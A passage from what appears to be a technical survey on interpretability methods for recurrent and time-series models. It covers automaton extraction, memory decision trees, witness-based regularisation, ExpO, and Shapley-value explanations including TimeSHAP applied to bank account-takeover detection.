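*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) compares the weighted average with two versions that push the network towards a single centroid. On film reviews, the error rate was 9.2% with the average, about 11% with the other two, and 10.3% with an ordinary LSTM of the same design. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, the rate was 0.8% with the average, and 4.1% and 6.7% with the other two. A state-regularised GRU, the type of network the theorems do cover, had an error rate of 13.6%. So on realistic data, the versions closest to an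 automaton were less accurate.

The states are also only partly meaningful. In the film-review model, one centroid was easy to interpret because the words most likely to lead to it were "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly". Another was harder to interpret, as its most likely words included "not", "or", "italian" and "never".

Hospital readings are also difficult because they are continuous. An automaton for a language needs one transition for each state and symbol, but there is no finite list of possible combinations of 35 vital signs and lab results. The model would still move among a few states that a doctor could inspect, but a neural network would determine when it moves. Someone could fit a small decision tree to the transitions out of each state, but they would then need to check how closely each tree matches the network.

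*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes a method that extracts automata after ordinary training and could in principle work with any type of recurrent network. State regularisation is therefore worthwhile only if it produces an automaton that is more accurate or much smaller than one extracted this way.

### Decision trees with a memory

Marton, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Trees That Remember*, dispense with the neural network. Their ReMeDe tree reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a short list of numbers as its memory, which starts at zero. Each test compares either one current input or one memory entry with a threshold. Each endpoint gives a prediction and an instruction for updating the memory:

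$$m_t = m_{t-1} + g_j \odot \tanh(W_j x_t)$$

Here $j$ is the endpoint that the input reaches, $W_j$ is that endpoint's table of weights, and $g_j$ contains a 0 or 1 for each memory entry. A 0 leaves the entry unchanged.

In their example, the tree has to remember whether the first number in a sequence was positive or negative, and report it when a signal, the number 1, appears. Suppose the first number is −0.25. The signal has not arrived and the memory is empty, so the tree adds tanh(−0.25), or about −0.24, to the memory. It ignores the small noise values that follow because the memory is no longer zero. When the signal arrives, the memory is negative, so the tree outputs −1. The tree has three tests in total and applies two of them at each step.

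The training method avoids the path-length estimator that tree regularisation needs. The tree makes hard yes-or-no choices when it predicts, but training ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient. This approximation, called a straight-through estimator, lets the gradient pass back through every earlier step, as in an ordinary recurrent network.

Marton and colleagues compared ReMeDe trees with LSTMs on five synthetic memory tasks, using 10,000 sequences per task. Both models had perfect accuracy on every task in all five trials. Always guessing the most likely answer at each position scored between 0.88 and 0.93, because the answer at most positions is 0. The trees had 26 nodes on average, including endpoints. For the simplest task, they averaged 22 nodes, although the hand-drawn solution needs only 7, so training did not find the shortest rule.

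Working through a tree of this kind can reveal errors that would be hard to find in an LSTM. In one small tree printed in the paper, the memory can be updated while its value is between −0.23 and 0.13, and each input is multiplied by 37.63 before tanh is applied. If the first number is 0.003, the memory becomes 0.11, so it can still be updated. A noise value of −0.01 then moves it to about −0.25, and the tree wrongly outputs a negative sign. Only about one sequence in 300 starts with a positive number small enough to cause this error, so a test set could easily miss it.

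There is little evidence beyond this. The delays in the sign-recall tasks were at most seven steps, so an ordinary tree given the last eight inputs would have had the number it needed. Marton and colleagues left out that comparison because they could always lengthen the delay until such a tree failed. They did not test on real data.

A ReMeDe tree would also be harder to read on hospital records. With 35 readings and five memory entries, each endpoint could have 175 update weights, and a test such as "memory entry 2 is below 0.3" would mean little without tracing how that number arose. At five tests per hour, a 15-hour stay would require 75 tests plus the memory updates. The tree has perfect fidelity because it is the model itself, but a person may not be able to simulate it. The same is true of the trees in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which converts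 trained networks into equivalent trees, unrolling recurrent ones over time.

### Soft trees and readable tests

One obstacle to interpreting soft trees, which send each example partly down every branch, is that they change when hard tests replace the soft ones after training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) reduces this change by gradually sharpening the tests during training. On a synthetic task with four classes, conversion lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained soft tree from 90.35% to 83.10%. With gradual sharpening, accuracy was 91.85% before conversion and 91.80% after. A neural network with a similar number of parameters reached 97.80%, six percentage points higher than the converted tree.

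The other obstacle is that each test usually combines many inputs. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) penalises tests that spread their weight over many inputs. On a dataset of wines, this reduced the effective number of inputs per test from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more errors among 36 test wines. On images of digits, the number fell from 45 to 9 and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. These trees keep their soft branches, so a person still has to combine every path to reproduce a prediction. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work, but doesn't remove it, with a penalty that concentrates each example on fewer endpoints.

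None of these three methods handles sequences. The bridge-maintenance model makes a decision every year but uses only the bridge's current condition. Gradual sharpening could probably be combined with a ReMeDe tree, since both rely on gradient descent, but with a memory, small errors in the conversion could accumulate over many steps.

### Choosing between a penalty and a built-in structure

The choice depends first on whether the explanation has to be the model itself. If a hospital must be able to trace every decision exactly, a mimic tree with a fidelity of 0.90 is inadequate, and so is the GRU-HMM, because its GRU remains a black box. A ReMeDe tree or a low-temperature state-regularised GRU could meet this requirement, but on present evidence neither is ready for hospital use. If an approximate account of typical behaviour is enough, the tree penalty has the advantages of working with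 an existing network and having been tested on real records.

The choice of method also depends on the type of input. State regularisation suits sequences of symbols, such as event codes or commands, in which a few states can summarise the past. For continuous readings, an HMM or a tree is easier to interpret because it relates the readings to typical ranges or thresholds.

A step-by-step mimic tree cannot show what a network remembers, so designs with interpretable parts built in are most useful when memory affects many of the network's decisions. The record-swapping experiment described earlier would test this before anyone redesigns the model.

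A small HMM and a very small GRU are also worth training before a hybrid. On TIMIT, an HMM with five states and 295 parameters reached an AUC of 0.890. On ventilation, a five-state HMM reached 0.698, far below the GRU with five hidden entries. A hybrid is worth its extra complexity only if it beats both baselines while staying small enough to read, and its reported size should include the HMM.

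## Training a sequence model to agree with simple local models

A simple model is easier to find if it only has to describe a few hours of a patient's record. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a training method that fits a separate simple model, the witness, around every time step and penalises the network, the predictor, for deviating from it. The simple rule can therefore change over the course of a patient's stay, whereas the tree penalty uses one tree for the whole dataset or one for each group.

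In this cooperative game, the witness reduces the deviation by fitting the predictor's outputs, and the predictor reduces it by producing outputs that are easier to fit. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) added proofs, a third objective and experiments on molecules.

### Three training objectives

Let $f$ be the predictor, $x_i$ its input at step $i$ and $B_i$ the window of steps from $i-\epsilon$ to $i+\epsilon$. The witness $\hat g_i$ is the member of a simple family $\mathcal G$, such as linear models, that best fits the predictor's outputs in the window. Its average deviation is

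$$D_i = \min_{g\in\mathcal G}\; \frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{j\in B_i} d\big(f(x_j),\, g(x_j)\big)$$

where $|B_i|$ is the number of steps in the window and $d$ is usually the squared difference. As with mimic trees, the true labels play no part in the fit.

The uniform objective minimises the prediction loss with a hard limit on the deviation in every window:

$$\min_f \sum_i \mathcal L(f(x_i), y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_i \le \delta \;\text{ for every } i$$

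The symmetric objective replaces the limit with a penalty:

$$\min_f \sum_i \big[\mathcal L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\, D_i\big]$$

Both players now minimise the same deviation over the same windows. But the windows overlap, so each output falls in many of them. With $\epsilon = 9$, the penalty compares an output in the middle of a long sequence with 19 witnesses, which may pull it towards different values.

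In the asymmetric objective, the witness still depends on the whole window, but the penalty compares each output only with the witness centred on its own step:

$$\min_f \sum_i \big[\mathcal L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\, d\big(f(x_i),\, \hat g_i(x_i)\big)\big]$$

The asymmetric objective is easier to program and runs faster. On the bearing data described below, Lee and colleagues trained on 20.6 sequences per second with the asymmetric objective and 14.6 with the symmetric one. An algebraic shortcut raised the symmetric speed to 20.4, but it works only for squared differences.

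Training alternates between the two players:

1. Choose the witness family and the window radius ε.
2. Run the predictor on a batch of sequences and record its output at every step.
3. Fit a witness to the recorded outputs in each window.
4. Hold the witnesses fixed and update the predictor, using the gradient of the prediction loss plus λ times the deviation.
5. Return to step 2, so that the witnesses follow the changed predictor.
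6. Repeat the run for several values of λ, including zero, and measure error and deviation on held-out sequences.

In 2018, Lee and colleagues saved time by applying the penalty to only 10% of the sequences in each batch. The method needs no equivalent of the path-length estimator, because the deviation changes smoothly with the predictor's output once the witness is fixed. A decision tree can therefore serve as a witness even though fitting a tree has no gradient.

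### The penalty as smoothing

The simplest witness is a constant, which fits a window best when it equals the average of the predictor's outputs there. If the predictor can take any value at each training point, and both loss and deviation are squared differences, the asymmetric game settles where

$$f(x_i) = \frac{y_i + \lambda\,\bar f_i}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average output in the window around step $i$. Each output lies between its target and this average.

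In a cycle of three steps with targets 0, 3 and 0, a radius of 1 and λ = 1, every window contains all three steps. The windows therefore share one average output, $\bar f$, and each output is $(y_i + \bar f)/2$. Averaging the three outputs gives $\bar f = (1 + \bar f)/2$, so $\bar f = 1$ and the outputs are 0.5, 2 and 0.5. They have the same average as the targets but are half as far from it. At λ = 10, they are 11 times closer to the average than the targets are, at about 0.91, 1.18 and 0.91.

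Linear witnesses smooth in the same way, but preserve local linear relationships instead of local averages. When one window covers all the data, the penalty leaves intact whatever the witness can express and divides the rest by 1 + λ. Smoothing improves the prediction if the 3 in the example is a faulty reading, but if it reflects a sudden deterioration in a patient, the penalty weakens the signal the doctor most needs.

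On longer sequences, the symmetric game smooths over more steps than the asymmetric game. With constant witnesses and a radius of 1, the asymmetric game pulls an output towards the average of three steps. The symmetric game pulls it towards the average of three such averages, which spans five steps with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

Unlike either game, the uniform objective changes nothing until a window exceeds the limit. The targets 0, 3 and 0 have an average squared deviation of 2 from their mean, so with δ = 2 the predictor can reproduce them exactly, whereas either game would smooth them at any λ above zero. With δ = 0.5, the uniform objective also gives predictions of 0.5, 2 and 0.5.

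These solutions describe a predictor that can set each training output independently. A real network shares its weights across all steps, so it can only approximate these solutions. The theorems also do not cover the network's behaviour on new sequences.

### How many points a window needs

A straight line fits any two points, so comparing a predictor with a line over two points cannot show whether the predictor is curved. Lee and colleagues call a window size effective if, for any predictor outside the witness family, there is some set of that many points on which no witness matches the predictor. For a linear witness with $d$ coefficients, counting the offset, the smallest effective size is $d+1$. For a tree of depth $k$ it is $2^k+1$, because the tree has up to $2^k$ leaves and can give each of $2^k$ points its own. These sizes are minimums, and a window that meets them can still reveal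 little if its points are nearly alike.

The bearing witness predicts each of four signals from the last two readings of all four, so it has 9 coefficients per output (eight weights and an offset) and needs at least 10 points. A radius of 9 gives 19 points, which is enough. However, Lee and colleagues chose this radius so that the witnesses for the first and last of the 20 forecast steps would be fitted to completely different data. This is only possible if the windows stop at the ends of the forecast, in which case the first and last windows contain just 10 points each, and a linear witness could fit about 90% of purely random variation in them.

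The stock witness uses the last seven days of four prices, so it has 29 coefficients per output. A radius of 6 gives it at most 13 points to fit, or only seven if the windows stop at the ends of the seven-day forecast. With so few points, an ordinary linear witness could match almost any predictor in the window, and the penalty would vanish.

On the stock data, the penalty has an effect only because Lee and colleagues fitted the witnesses by ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients and so prevents a perfect match. The strength of this second penalty therefore determines what the predictor is pushed towards. The reported errors suggest that they stored a 1% price change as 0.01. With inputs that small, the default ridge setting in scikit-learn would keep the weights near zero. The witness could then reproduce less than a tenth of the predictor's variation around its average,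 so it was probably little more than a constant. Anyone using this method should rescale the inputs and report the ridge setting along with λ.

The same arithmetic rules out a linear witness for a typical patient in the sepsis data. Even a witness that used only the current hour's 35 readings would have 36 coefficients and need 37 hours of data, but the records cover 15 hours on average. A witness limited to five chosen readings would need seven hours, and a tree of depth two would need five hours.

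### Results on vibrating bearings

The bearing data, from NASA, record the vibration of four bearings. Lee and colleagues cut the recordings into 200,736 sequences of 100 points and used the first 80 points of each to forecast the last 20. The predictor combined a convolutional layer, which detects short patterns, with an LSTM. For comparison, they fitted a single autoregressive model, which forecasts each value as a fixed weighted sum of recent values.

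The table shows results for the asymmetric game in units of 0.01. Error is the typical distance between forecast and truth, and deviation is the typical distance between predictor and witness. The last column measures how much the witness's coefficients change from one step to the next.

| Model | Error | Deviation | Change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 8.136 | 4.197 | 7.341 |
| λ = 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 | 7.197 |
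| λ = 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 | 5.706 |
| λ = 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 | 1.177 |
| λ = 100 | 9.794 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| Autoregressive model | 9.832 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the network's error is 1.696 lower than the autoregressive model's. At λ = 1, the network loses about 10% of that advantage and its deviation falls by 18%. At λ = 10, it loses about two thirds of the advantage and its deviation falls by 73%. At λ = 100, almost none of the advantage remains, and a user might as well choose the autoregressive model, which uses the same coefficients at every step of every sequence. The small improvement at λ = 0.1 could come from smoothing out noise, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or from chance, since the table has no repeated runs.

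The symmetric game gave nearly identical results, with errors at most about 0.03 higher and slightly lower deviations. Widening the window at λ = 1 made the coefficients steadier but increased both the error and the deviation, because each witness had to describe a longer stretch.

The random split between training and test data makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Neighbouring stretches of the same recording can fall on both sides of the split, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a new bearing.

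Lee and colleagues also plotted the witness coefficients over one forecast. For the penalised network, the coefficients were steady up to about the ninth step and then settled into a different pattern. They interpret this shift as a change in the signal, but it could also come from the windows used to fit the witnesses. If the windows stop at the ends of the forecast, those in the first half all begin at step 1 and those in the second half all end at step 20, so the data used for fitting would start to change in a different way near the middle of every forecast. Plotting many forecasts, or fitting witnesses beyond the 20 steps, would help separate the two explanations.

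### Share prices and molecules

The stock experiment used 15,912 sequences of daily price changes for S&P 500 companies, and the network forecast seven days from the previous 30. In units of 0.01, the penalty lowered the deviation from 0.571 to 0.427 and raised the error from 1.472 to 1.478. An autoregressive model had an error of 1.557, so the network kept 93% of its advantage, which looks like a good trade. But if the witness was nearly constant, the lower deviation mainly means that the forecasts varied less from day to day, and it would be weak evidence that they followed a readable autoregressive rule.

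The molecule experiment replaced time windows with neighbourhoods of chemically similar molecules. The predictor was a neural network that reads a molecule's structure, and the witnesses were small decision trees that test for chemical fragments. On Tox21, a set of 7,831 molecules with 12 toxicity labels, the symmetric game raised the predictor's AUC from 0.815 to 0.826. It also raised the share of molecule pairs within a neighbourhood that the witness and predictor ranked in the same order, from 0.735 to 0.759. The uniform objective raised this share to 0.764 but lowered the predictor's AUC to 0.744. A hard limit makes predictions much worse if even a few neighbourhoods do not follow a simple rule.

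About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer molecules, where a one-test tree fits perfectly and the penalty has no effect. For the rest, the benefit was visible in the trees. In one example, Lee and colleagues grew a tree for the unpenalised network until it matched that network as closely as the penalised network's tree matched the penalised network. The resulting tree was effectively a list of exceptions, because each test separated out a single molecule.

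### A network that outputs its own coefficients

In the experiments above, someone has to fit a witness to obtain the explanation. Lee and colleagues also tried an explicit version, in which the recurrent network outputs the coefficients and the forecast follows from them:

$$\mu_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \hat\theta_{k+1}\, x_{i-k} + \hat\theta_0$$

In this formula only, $x_i$ is the reading at step $i$. The network recomputes every $\hat\theta$ at each step from the whole history.

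The formula reproduces the forecast exactly, but its coefficients can be misleading. Suppose there is one reading, $x$, and the network always outputs a coefficient equal to $x$, so the forecast is $x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, which suggests that raising $x$ by 0.1 would raise the forecast by 0.3, but it would rise by 0.61. The network could also set all the coefficients to zero and put the whole forecast into the offset $\hat\theta_0$.

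To discourage this, training compares the weighted sum with a locally fitted autoregressive model and the offset with a local constant. On the stock data, this lowered the combined deviation from 0.754 to 0.531 and made the coefficients about 20% steadier, while the error rose only from 1.475 to 1.479. The coefficients became more trustworthy, but they still changed considerably from step to step.

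Later models use the same form. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) has networks output the coefficients for each earlier step, with penalties that favour few coefficients and slow changes in them. Because the coefficients depend on the readings, the problem with $x^2$ can still occur. *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes* (2026) avoids it by making the coefficients depend only on time. A coefficient of 3 then means that raising the earlier reading by 1 raises the prediction by 3, but the model must use the same coefficients for all patients at a given hour.

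### Explaining what would happen if an input changed

A witness fitted over time describes how the outputs changed over the sequence, but the doctor wanted to know whether a slightly better oxygen reading would have changed the prediction. The witness can get this wrong when readings move together. Suppose a network multiplies breathing rate by 0.8 and ignores heart rate, but in one window the two rise and fall in step. After scaling, ridge regression would give each a weight of about 0.4. The witness would match every output in the window, but it would wrongly predict that a drug that slows the heart without affecting breathing would change the output.

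Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) address the doctor's question directly in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. Their method, ExpO, randomly changes an input, runs the network on the altered copies and fits a linear model to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit. Unlike the predictor-witness game, ExpO also passes the gradient through the linear fit, so it can use ordinary training without alternating steps.

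The experiments with ExpO covered seven regression datasets and used LIME to produce the explanations. LIME explains a trained model's output for one input by fitting a simpler model, here a linear one, to the trained model's outputs for nearby inputs. ExpO's penalty reduced the error of these explanations by 28% to 97%, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. On records of 9,104 hospital patients, the penalty at least halved the explanation error without affecting how well the network predicted death.

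ExpO would take a lot of computation on sequences. A linear fit needs more altered copies than there are inputs, and a 15-hour stay with 35 readings an hour has 525 inputs, so each penalty calculation would need at least 526 altered stays. Plumb and colleagues offer a version that takes less computation by changing one randomly chosen input at a time, but it improved the explanations less on average. Independent random changes would also create implausible records, such as a temperature that jumps up and down every hour. Their paper reports no results on recurrent networks for either version.

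Plumb and colleagues also ran a controlled user study, which the work on tree regularisation lacks. They recruited 60 people online and kept 54, excluding those whose extremely long rounds suggested random clicking. Participants saw a predicted house price and had to move it into a target range by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanation. Each person worked with both an ordinary network and an ExpO network.

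| | Ordinary network | ExpO network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes needed | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Participants whose expectations it matched better | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The difference in the number of changes was statistically significant (p = 0.001). This is good evidence that better local explanations help people predict what a network will do. It does not show that they help people make better decisions, because the study hid the feature names and treated every change as equally practical. The study also did not use data collected over time, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a patient whose earlier readings cannot be changed.

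### Later methods for sequences

Both penalties concern only the network's outputs. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, apply a similar idea to the hidden state. They train a recurrent network together with a system that switches between linear rules as its state changes. Each rule is a linear approximation of the network's update around a chosen state, computed from the network's own weights. One penalty keeps the two systems' hidden states close at every step, and another keeps the chosen states near fixed points, which the update leaves unchanged.

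They tested this on a GRU with 100 state entries that had to remember the latest signal, positive or negative, on each of three channels. The trained network had eight fixed points, one for each combination of three signals. The linear system could follow a whole sequence on its own, with much less error than the usual method of linearising an ordinary network after training. That method also has to restart from the network's true state at every step. Like the automata extracted from state-regularised networks, the linear system describes both the outputs and how the memory changes.

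Joint training also changed the network. When Smith and colleagues applied it to an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task, the GRU's fixed points moved to the new arrangement. An explanation obtained this way therefore describes the retrained network and may be wrong about the original.

More recent forecasting models often use Transformers, which process all the steps of a sequence together. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) describes a training method that encourages part of one layer to resemble the forecasts of a simple autoregressive model. They report that accuracy on six datasets was mostly unaffected. But their similarity score compares how the two models arrange a set of examples, so the layer can score highly without calculating the autoregressive forecast. They also use the same simple model for the whole dataset,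 whereas Lee and colleagues fit a new one at each step.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, argue that developers of interpretable forecasters rarely test whether the explanations are faithful. Their model selects a small part of the recent data and forecasts from it, together with a learned seasonal pattern and each signal's average and spread. It forecast accurately with only 14–20% of the observations. Selecting data this way gives a firmer guarantee than a deviation penalty because the unselected values never enter the final calculation directly, though they still affect the selection and contribute to the average and spread. The selection also doesn't show how the model combines the chosen values, which a linear witness at least approximates.

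### Whether a linear description is readable

Lee and colleagues concede that a model which follows a known form locally "is not necessarily itself human-interpretable". The witness for the bearing data has 36 coefficients at each step, nine for each of the four signals. A 20-step forecast therefore has 720, more than any engineer would work through. Each witness also depends on the predictor's outputs up to nine steps later, so it can describe a forecast only after the network has made it.

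A linear rule is useful even to someone who does not read every coefficient. An engineer can use it to calculate whether a vibration will grow or die away, and a sudden change in the coefficients shows where the network's behaviour changed. Linear rules are most useful to people who already work with linear models. A doctor would probably learn more from a witness that uses a few familiar readings or a small tree, even if its deviation were higher.

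Even when the deviation is low, the witness may miss what makes the network better than a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. This linear copy accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large for ordinary least-squares fits, so the exact figures may partly reflect how Eshbaugh fitted the copy. The concern still applies to the bearings, because Lee and colleagues do not report how well the witnesses themselves forecast. At λ = 1, the network kept 90% of its advantage over the autoregressive model, and much of that advantage could come from the remaining deviation between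 the network and its witnesses.

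## Shapley values for the inputs of a recurrent network

A witness describes how a network's output varies over a stretch of time, whereas Shapley values divide a single prediction among its inputs. The players in this cooperative game are the inputs, rather than a predictor and a witness. If a network predicts a ventilation probability of 0.8 for a patient and would predict 0.3 with no information about the patient, the Shapley values add up to the difference of 0.5. The explanation is post hoc, so it works on any trained network.

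### The players, the payoff and the formula

A player can be one feature over the whole sequence, one time step with all its readings, or one cell, meaning a single reading at one step. A 15-hour sepsis record with 35 readings an hour has 35, 15 or 525 players respectively.

The payoff $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the network's output when the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and baseline values replace all the others. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

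$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution, the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the players join in random order. So the Shapley value of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orders.

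It is the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies four axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is 0.5 for the patient above.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.
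- Linearity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

### A flag and a trigger

Suppose a network reads three steps and outputs 1 if a flag appears at step 1 and a trigger at step 3, and 0 otherwise. Both are present, and the baseline for each is "off". The players are the three steps. The output changes from 0 to 1 when both step 1 and step 3 have joined the coalition, so whichever joins second makes the change. Each of them joins second in three of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Step 2 has a value of 0 because it never changes the output.

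A mimic tree that sees only the current step would miss the flag, whereas the Shapley values correctly show that step 1 matters. But like a list of important features, they don't show that the flag and the trigger work only together. The Shapley values would be the same for a network that adds 0.5 for each of the two, or for one that outputs 1 if either is present. An input's Shapley value is therefore not enough to predict what would happen if that input changed. Removing the trigger would lower the output to 0 in the original network and to 0.5 in the additive one, and would not change it in the third.

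The symmetry axiom is also important for sequences because it rules out dividing the credit by order of time. If the steps always joined in the order in which they happened, the flag would get 0 and the trigger 1, which satisfies the other three axioms. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the SHAP family of explanations and argued that three properties determine the Shapley value without symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved this with a fixed order of the same kind. Symmetry therefore needs its own justification, and it is reasonable here because the flag is as necessary as the trigger and a division by order of time would hide the network's use of memory.

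### Estimating the values with KernelSHAP

The formula requires the payoff of every coalition. An input with 35 features over 48 hours has 1,680 cells, so treating each cell as a player gives $2^{1680}$ coalitions, a number with 506 digits. Treating each hour as a player still gives about 281 trillion coalitions.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions:

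1. Draw a set of coalitions.
2. For each one, replace the absent inputs with baseline values and run the network.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which players are present, giving each coalition of size $s$ the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The coefficients of this model are the estimated Shapley values, and they are exact if the fit includes every coalition. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which in practice fixes the model's output for them and so guarantees efficiency. Among the others, very small and very large coalitions have the most weight. With 15 players, a coalition of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

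In the flag-and-trigger example, the regression gives coefficients of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. It predicts 0.5 when only the flag is present, but the network outputs 0. This error comes from the interaction that the Shapley values leave out. Reporting the regression's errors alongside its coefficients would therefore show readers that some inputs affect the output only in combination.

The best sampling method depends on the number of players. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared several estimators on tree-based models. With 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement was the most efficient. With 280 features, methods did better if they used more model runs for the features whose contributions vary most. Another option is to train a model to produce the explanations itself,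 as Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) did in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*.

### How TimeSHAP handles a sequence

KernelSHAP was designed for a single list of inputs. Applying it to a recurrent network's current step with the hidden state held fixed would ignore the contribution of everything that happened earlier. Treating the hidden state as one extra player would give the whole past a single Shapley value. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) instead changes inputs throughout the sequence and reruns the network from the start.

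They use each feature's average in the training data as the baseline. To explain features, they replace a feature with its average at every step. To explain steps, which they call events, they replace all the features of one event with their averages. These are separate games, but both divide the same total, the difference between the network's score for the real sequence and its score for a sequence of averages.

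Long histories have too many events to treat separately, so TimeSHAP first merges old ones into a single player:

1. Divide the sequence into the latest event and everything before it.
2. Treat the two parts as the only players and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes four runs of the network.
3. If the older part's value is at least as large as a tolerance η, in either direction, move the dividing line back by one event and repeat.
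4. Once the value falls below η, merge the older part into one player and estimate a separate value for each later event.

The older events remain in the game as a group, so the values still add up to the full difference. The tolerance limits only the group's net value, which can be small even if its members matter, because one old event might raise the score by 0.2 while another lowers it by 0.2. The group's effect can also cancel out across coalitions. If the old events raise the score by 0.3 when the recent events are absent and lower it by 0.3 when they are present, the group's Shapley value is zero. The four runs already give the group's effect in both cases, so a user could require both effects to be small before merging the old events. Moving the dividing line further back after the first success would help to reveal old events that offset each other.

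Cells need more grouping, so TimeSHAP first selects the events and features whose values exceed another threshold. Each cell where a selected event and a selected feature meet becomes a separate player. The remaining cells of each selected event form one player, as do the remaining cells of each selected feature, the merged old events, and everything else. In an example by Bento and colleagues, a sequence has 60 events and 10 features, and two events and three features pass the threshold. The 600 cells become 13 players, so exact values require only 8,192 coalitions. But if a feature raises the score at one event and lowers it at another, its total may fall below the threshold, and then none of its cells gets a separate value.

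### The account-takeover study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a GRU that detects takeovers of bank accounts by fraudsters. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were "enrolments", such as a password change or a login from a new device. On test data, the network caught 79.9% of frauds with a false-positive rate of 0.89%.

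They measured the effect of merging old events on 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged as fraud, using up to 32,000 sampled coalitions for each.

| Tolerance η | Average length | Median length | Longest | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 182.1 | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 69.0 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
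| 0.01 | 50.0 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 32.9 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 19.7 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

The TimeSHAP paper uses a tolerance of 0.025 and reports that this reduces sequences to 10% of their original length. The median falls to 10%, but the average falls only to 18%, and the longest sequence still has more than half its original length. The last column gives the ratio of the spread of the estimates over ten repeated runs to their average. This ratio is 0.98, so the spread is about as large as the average. Events with values near zero probably inflate it, but anyone using TimeSHAP on a long sequence should repeat the estimate before relying on small differences.

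On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events, the network gave a fraud score of 0.84, but the latest transaction contributed only 0.001. An enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48 and was followed by a login and then a transaction, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise from stolen accounts. The network had evidently detected the takeover before the latest transaction, which an explanation limited to the current event would have missed.

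The client's age had one of the highest average Shapley values, 0.09, and a later audit found that older clients had a higher rate of false positives. It was sensible to treat the values as grounds for suspicion and confirm it with a separate test, because the values alone would have been weak evidence of discrimination. Older people may be more common among fraud victims, and the study computed Shapley values only for flagged sequences, so a network that flags older people more often would produce a sample in which age stands out.

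The bank study explained the first alarm in each sequence. A recurrent network that makes hourly predictions in a hospital needs new Shapley values for each one. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, adapted TimeSHAP to do this for a GRU that predicts drug-resistant infections in intensive care from irregular records. Their explanations highlighted earlier cultures and the use of particular antibiotics.

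Comparing values from one hour to the next can be misleading, because each new hour adds players. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either the flag or the trigger is present. After step 1, the flag's value is 1. When the trigger arrives at step 3, the flag's value falls to 0.5, although the output has not changed and the network still stores the flag.

### Larger players or smaller ones

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses larger players than single features at single time steps. It groups statistically dependent features, then divides each group's history where its distribution changes. On electricity transformer records with 7 features and 128 steps, this produced about 24 players instead of 896 cells.

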